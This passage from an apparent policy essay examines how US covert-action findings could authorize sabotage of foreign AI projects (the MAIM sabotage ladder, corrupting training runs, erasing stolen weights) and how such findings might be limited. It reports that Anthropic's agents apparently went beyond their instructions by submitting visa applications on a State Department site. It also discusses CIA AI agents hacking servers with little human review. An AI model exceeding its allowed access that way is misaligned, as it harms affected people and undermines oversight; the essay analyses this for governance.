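Officials also had to deal with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, entering systems where they didn't belong. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and keep it from happening again.

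The CIA could not have used a finding against these agents, because they belonged to an American company and a covert action has to aim to influence conditions abroad. Clayton's remedy was an order to the developer, but he could not give one to a laboratory in China. A president who wanted to stop a foreign system from doing the same thing, or something much worse, might turn to the CIA.

None of these officials publicly proposed covert action against foreign AI. The idea of sabotage comes mainly from outside the government.

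### The sabotage ladder

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one country tried to use such a system to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

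Their sabotage comes in steps of increasing severity:

1. espionage against a rival's AI projects, including information about the scientists who work on them;
2. hidden interference that degrades the training of a model, sometimes through "extorted insiders";
3. attacks on data centers and the power plants that supply them;
4. strikes with bombs or missiles.

The reason for going this far is fear of what the winner could do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarizes the argument that the first country with superintelligence could use it to improve its hacking, battlefield strategy and weapons research until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Wildeford himself doubts that sabotage would keep the peace.

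Other critics focus on the plan's assumptions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, identifies a further assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of progress at which stopping a project would prevent the dangerous system.

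According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if laboratories became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, a rival could be left with only the threat of missiles, and firing them at a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that the right precautions could turn these threats into stable deterrence.

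This is fairly persuasive as a forecast of what governments will want to do, which is what matters for findings. A president who expects to sabotage foreign laboratories will want legal authority, even if the critics are right that it would end badly. The critics' point about hardened laboratories also applies to the wording of a finding, because if one document covered every step short of open war, the CIA could move on to a harsher method each time a milder one failed, without asking the president again.

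A secret finding is also an odd tool for deterrence, because a rival has to know about a threat to be deterred by it, and the American role in a covert action is supposed to stay hidden. The president could drop hints, or the rival could work out why its models kept failing. But large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the rival might retaliate for an accident. Covert sabotage is therefore better suited to delaying a project than to discouraging one.

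### An invented finding

The following sentence is invented. It borrows its structure, and the phrase "continuing, serious threat", from the detention standard in the memorandum of September 17, 2001:

> The Director of the CIA may undertake operations to disrupt or disable artificial intelligence systems abroad that pose a continuing, serious threat to the United States, and to disrupt or disable projects to develop such systems.

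A complete finding would also need the formal statements that section 3093 requires, but this one sentence would determine most of what the finding allows. It names no country or company, sets no end date and leaves each operation to the CIA director.

Suppose CIA analysts believe that a laboratory in Country A is training a model that will be exceptionally good at breaking into military networks. The director considers five measures. The table covers the case in which the president has added no other restrictions.

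| Measure | Does the sentence cover it? | Is written notice due under the six factors? | Who could approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on the laboratory | No, but spying needs no finding | No, though a general duty to inform applies | CIA officials |
| Disabling stolen model weights | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Probably | The CIA director |
| Corrupting a training run | Yes | Probably | The CIA director |
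| Cutting a data center's power | Yes | Yes | The CIA director |
| Acting against engineers | Disputable | Yes for violence, less clearly for bribery or blackmail | The director or the president, depending on how lawyers read the sentence |

### Spying on the laboratory

The CIA would first want to know what the laboratory is doing. It might recruit an employee or copy internal messages. Either would be intelligence collection rather than covert action, so the six factors don't apply.

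Congress might still hear about it. DeVine describes a practice of briefing only the "Gang of Four" (the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee) on especially sensitive collection programs. No statute provides for these briefings, and they leave no written record.

Spying makes the other four measures easier to carry out. A login that lets the CIA read the laboratory's training data may also let it change the data. If officers obtained the login to collect intelligence, they needed no finding at the time. The finding becomes relevant only when someone proposes using the login to do damage, and by then the CIA has already spent most of the money and taken most of the risk. The sabotage can look like a small addition to an existing operation, even though it is the more serious act.

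### Disabling stolen weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model. Suppose Country A's intelligence service steals the weights of an American company's model and runs it on rented servers in Country B, which is friendly to the United States. The CIA wants to break into the servers and erase the files.

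The invented sentence covers this because the system is abroad, even though Americans built it. It is less certain that the stolen model poses a serious threat. If it is only slightly better than models anyone can download for free, erasing it would achieve very little.

Two risks should be enough for written notice here, even though most of the six factors weigh against it. The operation is cheap, probably kills nobody and needs no new authority. But the erasure would show the thieves that someone had entered their servers, which could expose the CIA's methods, and Country B would be angry to learn what had happened on its territory. If the servers were in Country A instead, an official could argue that a thief's complaints would do no serious damage to relations.

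The government could also leave the theft case to prosecutors, who need no finding. Either the CIA or the Justice Department could therefore handle the same servers, and very different people would review the plan depending on which one did.

### Corrupting a training run

Training a large model can take months, during which thousands of chips repeatedly adjust its weights. The CIA could alter some of the training data or introduce small errors into the calculations, so that the laboratory spends a fortune on a mediocre model.

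The dangerous system doesn't exist at this stage, so the sentence covers the operation only because it includes "projects to develop such systems", which makes it much broader. Officials have to predict what a system will be able to do instead of showing what it can do now, probably from incomplete intelligence about the laboratory's computing power and what it hopes to build.

Notice is probably due because exposure would seriously damage relations with Country A. The risk to life is harder to judge, and a lawyer who thought only about the training run would miss it. Engineers test a model as they train it, so a successful saboteur has to introduce faults that the tests miss. The laboratory might then use the faulty model in a hospital or a chemical plant. An operation intended to prevent a dangerous AI system could produce one that is dangerous in a different way, and the people hurt might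 have nothing to do with the original threat.

### Cutting the power

This measure easily fits the word "disable." It is also the clearest case for notice, because the risk to life and the diplomatic risk are obvious.

A short power outage would set a laboratory's project back by perhaps a few hours, because laboratories regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. Backup generators may prevent even that loss. To delay the project by months, the CIA would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, perhaps at a substation or a power plant. The same equipment may supply homes and hospitals, so the operation most likely to cause a long delay is also the most likely to kill people.

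The director could still approve the attack alone under the invented sentence. He would probably ask the president first, because a foreign government might regard it as an act of war. But it would be unwise to rely on that, because after the 2001 memorandum the CIA apparently did not brief Bush on its specific interrogation techniques for years.

### Acting against engineers

The invented sentence mentions systems and projects but not people. A careful lawyer would conclude that it does not authorize action against the laboratory's staff, but a more ambitious one would argue that a project is largely the people working on it, and that losing the chief engineer would disrupt it at least as much as losing electricity.

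The second reading could cover offering engineers money to leave, blackmailing them into sabotage, spreading lies to ruin their careers, and kidnapping or even killing them. Killing them would also raise questions under the executive order against assassination, and the argument Clinton's lawyers used for bin Laden would hardly apply to someone who writes software for a company.

The 2001 memorandum was stricter on this point because it required the person himself to pose the danger. The invented sentence requires only that the system pose a threat, so it could cover a harmless engineer whose removal would be useful. CIA headquarters stretched even the stricter standard within six months.

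Congress should receive notice of any plan to kill or kidnap. It is less clear whether it should receive notice of blackmail, but blackmail can also put a life at risk, because a government might execute an engineer it caught working for the CIA.

Who decides depends on how lawyers, who would probably work for the CIA, interpret the sentence. If they read it as excluding people, adding them is a significant change that the president has to authorize. If they read it as including people, the director can go ahead.

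A little-noticed rule could bring the matter back to the White House. Under section 3093(h) of the U.S. Code, the president must have a written plan for responding to a leak of "each type of activity" within a covert action. Blackmail and attacks on power stations are clearly different types of activity from erasing files, so each should have its own plan. Preparing one would at least make someone near the president consider how the operation would look if it became public. But having a plan doesn't count as approving the activity, and the rule sets no deadline for writing one.

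### What counts as a threat

The analysis so far has taken the CIA's judgment of the laboratory for granted. That judgment would be harder to make, and harder for others to check, than one about a suspected terrorist.

The government began using a new term for AI before defining it. Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, that tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing, as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The order also directs the administration to propose a federal definition of the new term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, but officials now use it for all AI. A finding aimed at "foreign super intelligence" could therefore cover anything from a translation app to a hypothetical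 machine that might overpower every army.

The invented sentence avoids that term, but "serious threat" has a similar weakness. Investigators can look for a man's plan to bomb an embassy, but a model that finds flaws in software can help someone attack a network or repair it, and its weights don't determine which. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that it is hard to separate destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses. Their strategy needs rivals to agree on where that line is, while a standing finding would let the CIA draw it alone and in secret.

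The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly such judgments can change. Two weeks after forcing the company's two models offline, the government partly restored one of them for a limited group of American partners. According to The Straits Times, the orders came with very little explanation. Officials may have had good reasons that they couldn't publish. But Anthropic, an American company, could argue its case, and officials could lift the restrictions if they had been wrong. If the CIA ruined a foreign laboratory's training run, the laboratory would not know there was a decision to contest, and the run would be hard to restore.

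The meaning of "serious threat" would also shift as the technology improved. A model that alarms the CIA today may be unremarkable in three years, when dozens of companies and some universities can build one like it. If officials kept the original standard, the finding would gradually cover all of these developers. It would be more sensible to raise the standard as defenses improved, but officials could do either without the president's signature.

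Commercial rivalry complicates this further. STL.News reports that Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." He was talking about policy on American AI, and many people in both parties would agree. But if officials counted falling behind as a threat to the United States, a foreign company could become a target just by building the best model. The invented sentence does not rule this out.

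### The pressure to act fast

Officials often stress speed in their statements about AI. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Ratcliffe as saying "We have to move fast" and "be aggressive". The remark suggests how CIA officials might react to a slow review, but it isn't evidence that Ratcliffe wants faster approval of covert action, because he was explaining how the agency should adopt new technology.

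The five measures differ greatly in urgency. A laboratory may train a model for months, and a large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so the president would have time to consider an operation against either one. A thief can copy stolen weights to another country in hours, but even then the president could use the 48-hour rule for emergencies.

A stronger argument for approval in advance is that an attack may already be in progress. If a foreign AI system were breaking into American hospitals one after another, few people would want the CIA to wait for a meeting before shutting down the server it ran on. A president could reasonably authorize that response beforehand. But this argument covers only systems that are attacking someone. It doesn't justify letting the director decide alone to ruin a laboratory's training run because of what the model might do next year.

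Haste would also make mistakes more likely. Analysts who must decide within a day whether a project is dangerous will rely more on guesses. If they think of the threat as a digital nuclear weapon, they may understandably feel that missing a dangerous project would be far worse than sabotaging a harmless laboratory. But the laboratory might belong to a nuclear-armed government, which could take the sabotage as the first move in a larger attack.

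### One approval for many acts

The CIA is itself adopting AI, which could change what it means to approve an operation. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said the agency recently produced its first intelligence report generated entirely by AI. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also reports that the center in charge of covert hacking will use AI more. Nobody has publicly said that the CIA lets AI agents carry out covert actions, but hacking is an obvious place to try them.

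In the stolen weights example, copies can spread quickly, so the director might approve a single operation to find and erase the model wherever it appears abroad. A team of hackers would work through a list of servers and could stop to discuss difficult cases. An AI agent that broke into one server a minute would reach about ten thousand in a week, possibly in dozens of countries. Some might belong to hospitals or universities whose staff didn't know the files were there.

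Senior officials could have considered each of the dozen or so operations reported under the 2018 cyber finding. Approving every server separately would defeat the purpose of using an AI agent, so the choice of targets would depend on the instructions someone wrote at the start and how well the software followed them.

Ellis stressed that humans will continue to make the important decisions, which is reassuring only if officials consider the choice of target important. Otherwise, the director could approve the campaign, let software choose every server, and truthfully say that a human had made the important decision.

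Section 3093 doesn't resolve this, because a single covert action can include many activities. The CIA could send the committees one notice for the whole campaign, which would often be the sensible reading of the law because Congress couldn't use ten thousand notices. But members who read about a plan to erase stolen files might not realize that it included a server in a hospital in an allied country, and the CIA might not know either until the agent reached the server.

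An agent might also go beyond its instructions, as Anthropic's apparently did on the State Department's website. Clayton told AI companies that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". By that standard, the CIA would be responsible for its own AI agents. It would have to report the episode to the committees, because the law requires agencies to tell them about "significant failures". But the report would come only after the damage, and only if the agency noticed what its software had done.

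### What notice would and wouldn't do

Supporters of a broad finding on AI can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the most dangerous measures would still require written notice to Congress, normally before they began. An attack on a power supply or a plan to kidnap an engineer clearly meets the six factors, and corrupting a training run probably does too. The CIA could not lawfully keep such plans from Congress as it kept the plan for assassination teams.

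Notifying Congress might also matter more than it has recently. Democrats won new majorities in Congress in November 2026, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate what AI companies have done over the past two years. Committee leaders from the opposing party are more likely to read a notice skeptically and to threaten to cut funding for an operation they dislike.

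This reply works best for a single dramatic operation. It is weaker for the spying that precedes it and for an automated campaign that begins small, where officials can honestly believe that no step is significant. The president can also restrict or delay a notice.

The director would still make the decision even if notice were prompt and complete. The president could learn of an attack on a foreign power station at about the same time as the committees, or pay as little attention as some committee members do.

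The committees would also struggle to judge whether the threat was real. In 2002 a senator could understand the claim that a prisoner knew about a planned attack, although he couldn't check it. To assess a claim that a half-trained model will be able to break into military networks, he would need to know how the laboratory trains it, how fast such models improve and how reliable the CIA's sources are. Most of the people who could best help him work for AI companies, which have a financial interest in what happens to their foreign competitors, or in universities, where few have the necessary security clearance.

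Clayton's two jobs add to the problem. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the agencies that would assess foreign AI, and section 3093 makes him one of the officials who must keep the committees informed about covert action. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, he is supposed to ensure that America keeps its world lead in AI. He may keep the two roles apart, but if he told the committees that a foreign laboratory was a serious threat, they would have to work out whether he meant a threat to American lives or to America's lead in AI.

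## Ways to limit a standing finding

Notifying Congress leaves the decision with the person named in the finding. A stronger limit has to narrow what that person may decide or require someone else's approval as well. The president can write such limits into the finding, but a successor can remove them by signing a new document. Statutory limits last longer, though Congress has to get them past a veto.

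### End dates

An end date keeps a finding from remaining in force indefinitely. In November 1987, the congressional committees investigating the Iran arms sales recommended that every finding lapse after one year unless the president certified that it was still in the national interest. A White House summary in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* (1987) records the proposal. Reagan had ordered a similar yearly limit in NSDD 286 a month earlier, but Congress did not include one in the 1991 act.

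In August 2026 an essay in Common Dreams considered a stricter version, in which a finding would expire unless an intelligence committee renewed it by recorded vote. The record would make it harder for members to claim later that they hadn't known about the program.

The committee vote probably has a constitutional flaw. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, by which Congress overruled the executive without sending the president a bill to sign. A committee that could end a covert action by refusing to renew it would have a similar power. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the end date in law, leaving renewal to the president, and requiring a nonbinding committee vote before he decides. He could ignore a "no" vote, but the committee's members help write the CIA's budget, which would give him a reason to take it seriously.

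Whoever renews the finding may do it without much thought. The best evidence to the contrary is a White House review of all active findings after the Iran affair. The review concluded that nearly one-third of Reagan's covert operations should end, according to sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Calls for Ending a Third of Covert Acts*, though a White House official denied that figure. Some operations were outdated and others had gone astray. Officials had also kept some findings active as an "umbrella" for future operations, with nothing happening under them. But officials reviewing findings just after a scandal have unusual reasons to be strict, so the review is weak evidence of how they would treat a tenth renewal.

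### The 60-day clock

The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is much stricter, because the fighting is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. The president has to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The 60 days start with that report, and he can take another 30 days to withdraw the forces safely.

Presidents have avoided the deadline in two main ways, which Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) traces to the 1980s. One way is to deny that the fighting amounts to "hostilities". Obama's lawyers argued this about the 2011 airstrikes in Libya, partly on the grounds that American forces were in little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on boats. The other way is to treat one long conflict as several short ones. During clashes with Iran in 1987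 and 1988, Reagan sent Congress separate reports and sometimes declared the matter closed, which restarted the clock each time.

The 2026 war with Iran is the hardest test so far. The administration declared in May that hostilities had ended, then told Congress in July that military action had restarted. Another 60 days had passed by September 24, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, and the war was continuing.

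On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing Trump to withdraw. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that this was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 law. But the measure was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president and which administrations of both parties consider unconstitutional. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Similar resolutions failed in the Senate by 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November.

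The deadline also changed fewer votes than some senators had suggested it would. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* quotes John Curtis, a Utah Republican, as saying he would "not support ongoing military action beyond a 60-day window" without congressional approval. But he was not among the four Republicans who backed the June resolution. Trump's claim was useful because it would have let Curtis argue that the ceasefire had changed the situation.

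Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* makes a reasonable case that the law still matters. Courts have never enforced it, but it leads presidents to explain themselves in writing and lets opponents force votes. In 1983, after hostile fire killed Marines in Lebanon, Congress declared that the law's time limit on the deployment had started to run, then set its own limit by authorizing the mission for 18 more months. Reagan signed the bill.

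Lawyers can dispute whether a naval blockade counts as hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, but they could not plausibly dispute whether a finding's end date had passed. Expiry would also cut off funding, because section 3094(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids spending on a covert action without a finding. The War Powers Resolution has no such automatic cutoff, and reformers want to add one.

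But officials could claim that an older finding covered the same operation. The secret deadline would also lack the public pressure that gives the 60-day clock what force it has, because most members of Congress wouldn't know the deadline had passed.

### National emergencies

Yearly renewal by the president has a poor record. Little recounts that a Senate committee in the 1970s found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them.

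Presidents simply renewed them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on November 14, 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list from June 2026, shows it still in effect after its latest renewal in November 2025. The total has grown as well:

| Date | National emergencies in effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 31 | Fortune (2019) |
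| February 2021 | 38 | Federation of American Scientists (2021) |
| March 2026 | At least 48 | The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* |

Some presidents have left an emergency in effect after dropping the measures it was meant to support. In April 1980 Carter declared a second emergency to restrict dealings with Iran. The following January he lifted the restrictions but kept the emergency, much as Reagan's officials kept unused findings to cover other operations.

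These numbers overstate the neglect somewhat. By the time of Fortune's count, presidents had declared 58 emergencies since 1979, so 27 had ended. Most of the rest freeze the property of particular people, and a president may renew such sanctions because he still wants them. But the 1976 act gives Congress little power to stop him. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

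An annual signature is probably too easy a requirement for renewing a finding. A better rule would make the president attach a list of the past year's operations and who approved each one. Any part of the finding that nobody had used would lapse. This would remove unused broad authorities before they could cover later operations, though it could also encourage officials to run a small operation just to keep an authority from lapsing.

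### The 2001 force authorization

Adding an end date later is much harder than including one at the start. A few days after September 11, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), which allows force against those responsible for the attacks and those who harbored them. It has no end date and names no country.

In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Representative Barbara Lee to repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force after 240 days, but House leaders removed the amendment before the full chamber could vote. The same year, the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside Rand Paul's proposal to end the authorization after six months. Some opponents wanted to agree on a replacement first, which is a fair concern while troops are fighting. But some operation will nearly always depend on an old authority, so opponents could raise the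 same objection every year.

Meanwhile, presidents found new uses for the 2001 authorization. In 2014, Obama was sending Congress almost weekly reports on airstrikes against the Islamic State, according to Just Security. His administration then decided that the authorization covered the campaign, so the 60-day clock was no longer a problem. Because Congress had set no end date in 2001, opponents of the campaign needed a majority to take the power away, when supporters could have been the ones who needed a majority to keep it.

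### Named targets, named places and excluded acts

A list of targets or countries limits where and against whom the CIA may act. To add one, the president would sign a Memorandum of Notification (MON) and Congress would receive notice. Clinton's memoranda on bin Laden and his circle worked roughly this way. But officials can't name a person or laboratory they haven't yet discovered. Naming a country is easier, but as the Iran findings show, it doesn't stop the purpose from growing.

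A finding can list excluded acts, which limits the means an operation may use and, if the list is drafted well, its purpose. Section 3093(f) already forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". That exclusion depends on intent, so it wouldn't clearly forbid planting a false story in a foreign newspaper, even if American papers then repeated it. A ban based on likely outcomes is firmer. For example, the August 2026 hacking memorandum forbids approving operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

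Exclusions also cover only what the drafters think of. The 2001 memorandum didn't mention interrogation, and the CIA treated the omission as permission. A finding should therefore list the methods it allows and explicitly rule out all others.

### Fresh approval for the most dangerous steps

A president can limit a standing finding by level of approval, delegating routine operations but keeping the decision on anything lethal or destructive. There are good precedents for this in Biden's 2022 rules on targeting and, for the riskiest countries, in the military's standing order against al Qaeda.

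The added delay is modest. Under the White House directive of 1987, senior officials normally received the papers four days before they met to discuss a finding or an MON. When time was short, the president could skip the meeting and decide from the officials' comments. For emergencies, the directive had a rule much like the 48-hour rule in section 3093.

The president's attention is a bigger constraint. At the 2010 pace of drone strikes in Pakistan, about one every three days, a president who had to approve each one might have started signing without reading. This limit works best when few operations need his approval. It also doesn't restrain a president who is more eager to act than the CIA is.

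### Records and audits

Without written records, nobody can tell whether officials obeyed a finding's other limits, though the records don't narrow the finding themselves. NSDD 286 required a memorandum of each presidential decision on a finding and put an NSC official in charge of the signed copies. Neither that rule nor the 2010 requirement to record notices to Congress covers approvals that a CIA director or a field officer gives under a broad finding. Tenet's short-lived rule on written detention approvals did cover such approvals, and it would have been harder to drop if the finding itself had required written approvals.

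Inspectors general can then check the records. The Iran-Contra committees recommended that the intelligence committees have their own audit staff and that the CIA have an independent inspector general confirmed by the Senate, a post Congress later created. In 2009 the House committee proposed audits every three years. That would be too slow for cyber operations, which may be over in weeks, but a yearly audit of a sample would be practical. Auditors mostly find problems after the harm is done, so they are a better check on a long program than on a single attack.

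### Denying the money

However broad a finding is, Congress can stop a particular activity by denying funds for it under section 3094(b). The 1984 ban on military aid to the Contras showed how strong this power is.

However, Congress can usually use its control over funding only late. The U.S. Code lets the CIA director pay for an operation from the agency's Reserve for Contingencies after notifying the committees. Officials can also move money from another activity if the new one has a higher priority and meets an urgent or practical need. In either case, the CIA can begin before Congress next votes on a budget. Cheap operations are even harder to control through funding, because hackers who already have salaries and computers need little extra money to erase someone's files.

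Passing a funding ban is also difficult. Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that the new Democratic majorities will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and could not override a veto. Their best chance is to attach limits to legislation Trump wants. Senator Tim Kaine said in November that Democrats were considering using talks on a stopgap funding bill to do this (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). The same approach could put an end date on findings.

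### Leaks, presidential power and legitimacy

Some limits carry a greater risk of leaks than others. A committee vote on renewal normally adds no readers, since the members already receive the finding. But if the president has restricted the finding to the Gang of Eight, he would have to share it more widely for the full committee to vote. The eight could vote instead, which would protect the secret but exclude most of the committee. A list of named targets is more sensitive because a leak would warn them, so the names belong in an annex with fewer readers.

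Presidents also claim a constitutional right to run covert action with little interference. In 1987 the Republican minority on the Iran-Contra committees argued that only the president could weigh the circumstances and decide when to notify Congress, although they thought Reagan had waited too long in that case. In 1990 George H. W. Bush defended presidential authority by vetoing an intelligence authorization bill, the first such veto, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*.

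The claim is most convincing for emergencies, when waiting could be deadly, and a limit can make an exception for those. It is a weaker argument against an end date. The Justice Department accepted in 1980 that Congress could put a 60-day limit on the use of the armed forces. If so, it is hard to see why Congress couldn't also set a deadline for CIA officers.

A president might still ignore the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. This is a serious weakness of every statutory limit, though a clear rule makes violations easier to recognize.

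The essay in Common Dreams sets out the renewal vote, but its author then had second thoughts because "a statute that regulates a practice licenses it". He would instead forbid covert action meant to change the composition or constitutional order of a foreign government, and use deadlines only to enforce the ban and to govern other intelligence work.

This objection is weak for covert action in general, because American law has treated it as a lawful activity since at least 1974 and an end date would concede very little. The objection is stronger for new practices. If a president signed careful rules for sabotaging foreign AI laboratories, officials might come to see sabotage as a normal tool, and other governments could copy the rules. A ban avoids this but must define precisely what it forbids, since officials who speak of "regime alteration" in Cuba could say the ban didn't apply to them.

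### The AI finding, redrafted

The invented finding on AI threats let the CIA director decide almost everything. A version with limits might read:

> For twelve months, the Director of the CIA may disable two kinds of artificial intelligence system in the countries listed in the annex: systems that are attacking computers in the United States, and stolen copies of American models that could help someone cause mass deaths. Before each operation, the Attorney General must agree in writing that the target fits this description. If an attack is under way, the Director may act first and seek agreement within 48 hours. Only I may approve an operation that interferes with a model in training or destroys equipment. No operation may injure, detain, threaten or blackmail anyone, cut off power that civilians use, or serve a company's commercial interests. Software may not attack a computer that no person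 has checked. This finding authorizes nothing else. I will renew it only after reading a list of every operation carried out under it.

Four of the five measures from the earlier example would now need a new decision. The delays are rough estimates, based on the four days that NSDD 286 allowed for reading papers.

| Measure | New decision needed | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on the laboratory | None | None |
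| Disabling stolen model weights | The attorney general's, plus the president's if the country is not on the list | Hours to a few days |
| Corrupting a training run | The president's | About a week |
| Cutting a data center's power | The president's, plus an MON if civilians use the same supply | One to two weeks |
| Acting against engineers | The president's, in an MON | One to two weeks |

A week matters little for the last three, which target slow projects. The president would also have to confront the worst risks himself. To blackmail an engineer, for example, he would have to sign a document lifting his own ban on blackmail, and the committees or the Gang of Eight would receive it.

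The attorney general's review is a weaker safeguard. John Ashcroft approved the CIA's interrogation methods in 2002 based on facts the agency supplied, and a later attorney general could just as easily accept its account of a foreign model. To check that account, the attorney general would need independent technical experts and access to the underlying intelligence. Recruiting those experts could take months and should happen before the president signs the finding, so that it doesn't delay an operation.

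The limits would cause the longest delays when stolen weights spread quickly. If copies appeared on ten thousand servers, ten reviewers, each checking one server every five minutes, would need about three and a half days, working around the clock in shifts. The thieves could make more copies in the meantime. The reviewers could start with the servers where someone was running the model and leave unused copies, such as a hospital's forgotten backup, for later. If a copy turned up in a country outside the annex, the president could add the country under the 48-hour rule, so the delay would depend mainly on how quickly his staff could reach him.
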